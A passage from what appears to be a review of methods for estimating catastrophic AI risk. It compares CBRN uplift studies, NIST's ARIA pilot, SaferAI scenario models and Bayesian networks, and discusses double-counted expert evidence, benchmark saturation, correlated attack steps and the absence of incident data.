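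*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) directly compares the performance of people with and without AI on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tasks. The framework, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, sets criteria in advance for who may take part, which attacks count and what improvement is large enough to matter. Participants, who have only a little relevant education, write plans for a simulated attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists grade the plans without knowing who used AI.

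One group plans with AI from the start, and another uses only public tools such as a search engine. A third plans without AI on the first day and revises its plans with AI on the second. The design therefore measures how much AI helps with writing a plan and with improving one. No group revises its plans without AI, so some of the third group's improvement may come from the extra day of work.

In Gupta and colleagues' study, graders sometimes rated plans written with AI as equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. The graders judged written plans, not whether participants could carry them out, and the framework does not estimate how many people would attempt an attack. It still measures one input to a risk model much more directly than a benchmark does.

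The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ARIA pilot (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) combines model testing, red-teaming and field testing, in which people use a system in realistic conditions. The results feed into a measurement tree, where each branching point summarises the results below it using a rule that the designers choose. The choice of rule can greatly change the overall score. If three tests give risk scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, averaging them gives 0.5, while taking the highest gives 0.9.

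| Approach | Main evidence | How it sets weights | Whether it can follow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's scenarios | Incident data, benchmark scores, expert estimates | Equal weight for each expert, one benchmark for each quantity | New scores change the estimate, but attackers and defences stay fixed until analysts revise them |
| Bayesian-network thresholds | Test results, incidents, expert estimates, defences | Conditional probabilities | Yes, as evidence arrives, but feedback loops need an extended network |
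| CBRN uplift framework | Specialists' grades for plans with and without AI | Compares average grades with criteria set in advance | Only by repeating the study under the same criteria |
| NIST's ARIA | Model tests, red-teaming, field tests | Rules chosen by the designers | Only by repeating the tests with the same tree |

Unlike the joint model, none of these approaches includes a hidden trend shared by several sources. The joint model's results could be used in a Bayesian network, which can accept a range of possible capability levels instead of a single score. If the 123-minute and 244-minute puzzles were equally likely to be the hardest a system could solve, the malware estimate would be about 42%, halfway between the experts' averages for the two puzzles.

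### Evidence counted twice

An expert who has seen benchmark results is not an independent source. In the network example, the benchmark raised the probability of crossing the threshold from 20% to 43%. If an expert who has seen that result judges the system dangerous, and the analyst treats the opinion as new evidence of equal strength, the probability rises to 69%. If the expert relied only on the benchmark, the probability should stay at 43%.

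Participants in the 2026 workshop noted that experts struggle to give informed judgements without evaluation results or incidents. Jackson and colleagues add that analysts often turn to experts because existing tests do not measure what a risk model needs. In SaferAI's method, experts only estimate what a given score would mean. This avoids counting the score twice, but their estimates cannot confirm that the score is right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that expert opinion can reflect personal bias, and use structured discussion and several experts to limit it. The malware study recommends tests that more closely resemble real attacks, including uplift studies, so that experts have less to infer.

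### Saturated benchmarks and correlated steps

Once AI systems saturate a benchmark, the risk estimated from it stops rising. SaferAI chooses benchmarks that leave room for improvement, but that room can disappear quickly. In May 2024, the leading model, GPT-4o, solved 12.5% of Cybench. In October 2025, the best system used in the cyber models solved 55%. Switching to a harder benchmark requires a new round of expert estimates. Murray and colleagues hope to combine several benchmarks into one underlying measure of capability, much as Ho and colleagues did for general benchmarks.

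The steps of an attack are also correlated. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether AI will give attackers a 30% or a 70% chance of success at each of three steps, and considers both equally likely. If the steps are independent, the attack's expected chance of success is 12.5%. If one underlying ability makes the chances all 30% or all 70%, it is 18.5%. The probability that all three are high also rises from one in eight to one in two, so assuming independence understates the probability of severe outcomes.

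SaferAI's method deals with part of this problem. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous ones succeeded, and the benchmark level and the choice of expert affect several steps at once. It leaves out other links, such as more criminals attempting an attack because it has become easier. Murray and colleagues say they simplified these links to keep the calculation manageable. They also point out that if tests fail to reveal what AI systems can do, the risk estimates for all scenarios will be too low at once, and this could matter more than any other uncertainty.

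Workshop participants were wary of solving the problem by adding detail. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has 45. There is too little data to estimate so many relationships, and a complicated model can seem more accurate than it is.

### No record of harms to check against

Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Even ordinary cyberattacks are poorly documented, because victims often keep quiet and failed attempts go unreported. Incident reports also don't usually show whether AI played a part.

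Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions for uplift studies before the results are known. They also expect some effects to appear in security companies' data. For example, one of their models predicts that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for these companies to notice. If attacks did not increase after saturation, that would count against the model. A rise would not prove that AI was the cause, because AI capability, defences and criminal methods are all changing at once.

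Workshop participants also favoured testing parts of a risk model, since no one can yet test the whole. For example, a controlled trial could check the estimated success rate at one step, but not the estimated number of attackers. Participants wanted analysts to record the assumption behind each number and to revise the model when important evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable system, as well as on fixed dates.

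Many participants saw current totals as lower bounds, because any set of scenarios covers only some of the ways harm could occur. SaferAI's totals probably also understate rare, extremely costly attacks, because its experts describe their uncertainty about average damage rather than the full range of damage across attacks.

Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend keeping several models with different structures. Two models' estimates of annual damage might differ tenfold, but if both show the same defence reducing damage most, that may be enough to choose a defence. Both might also show risk rising, even if they give different levels of risk. Such agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same benchmark, because they then share its errors.
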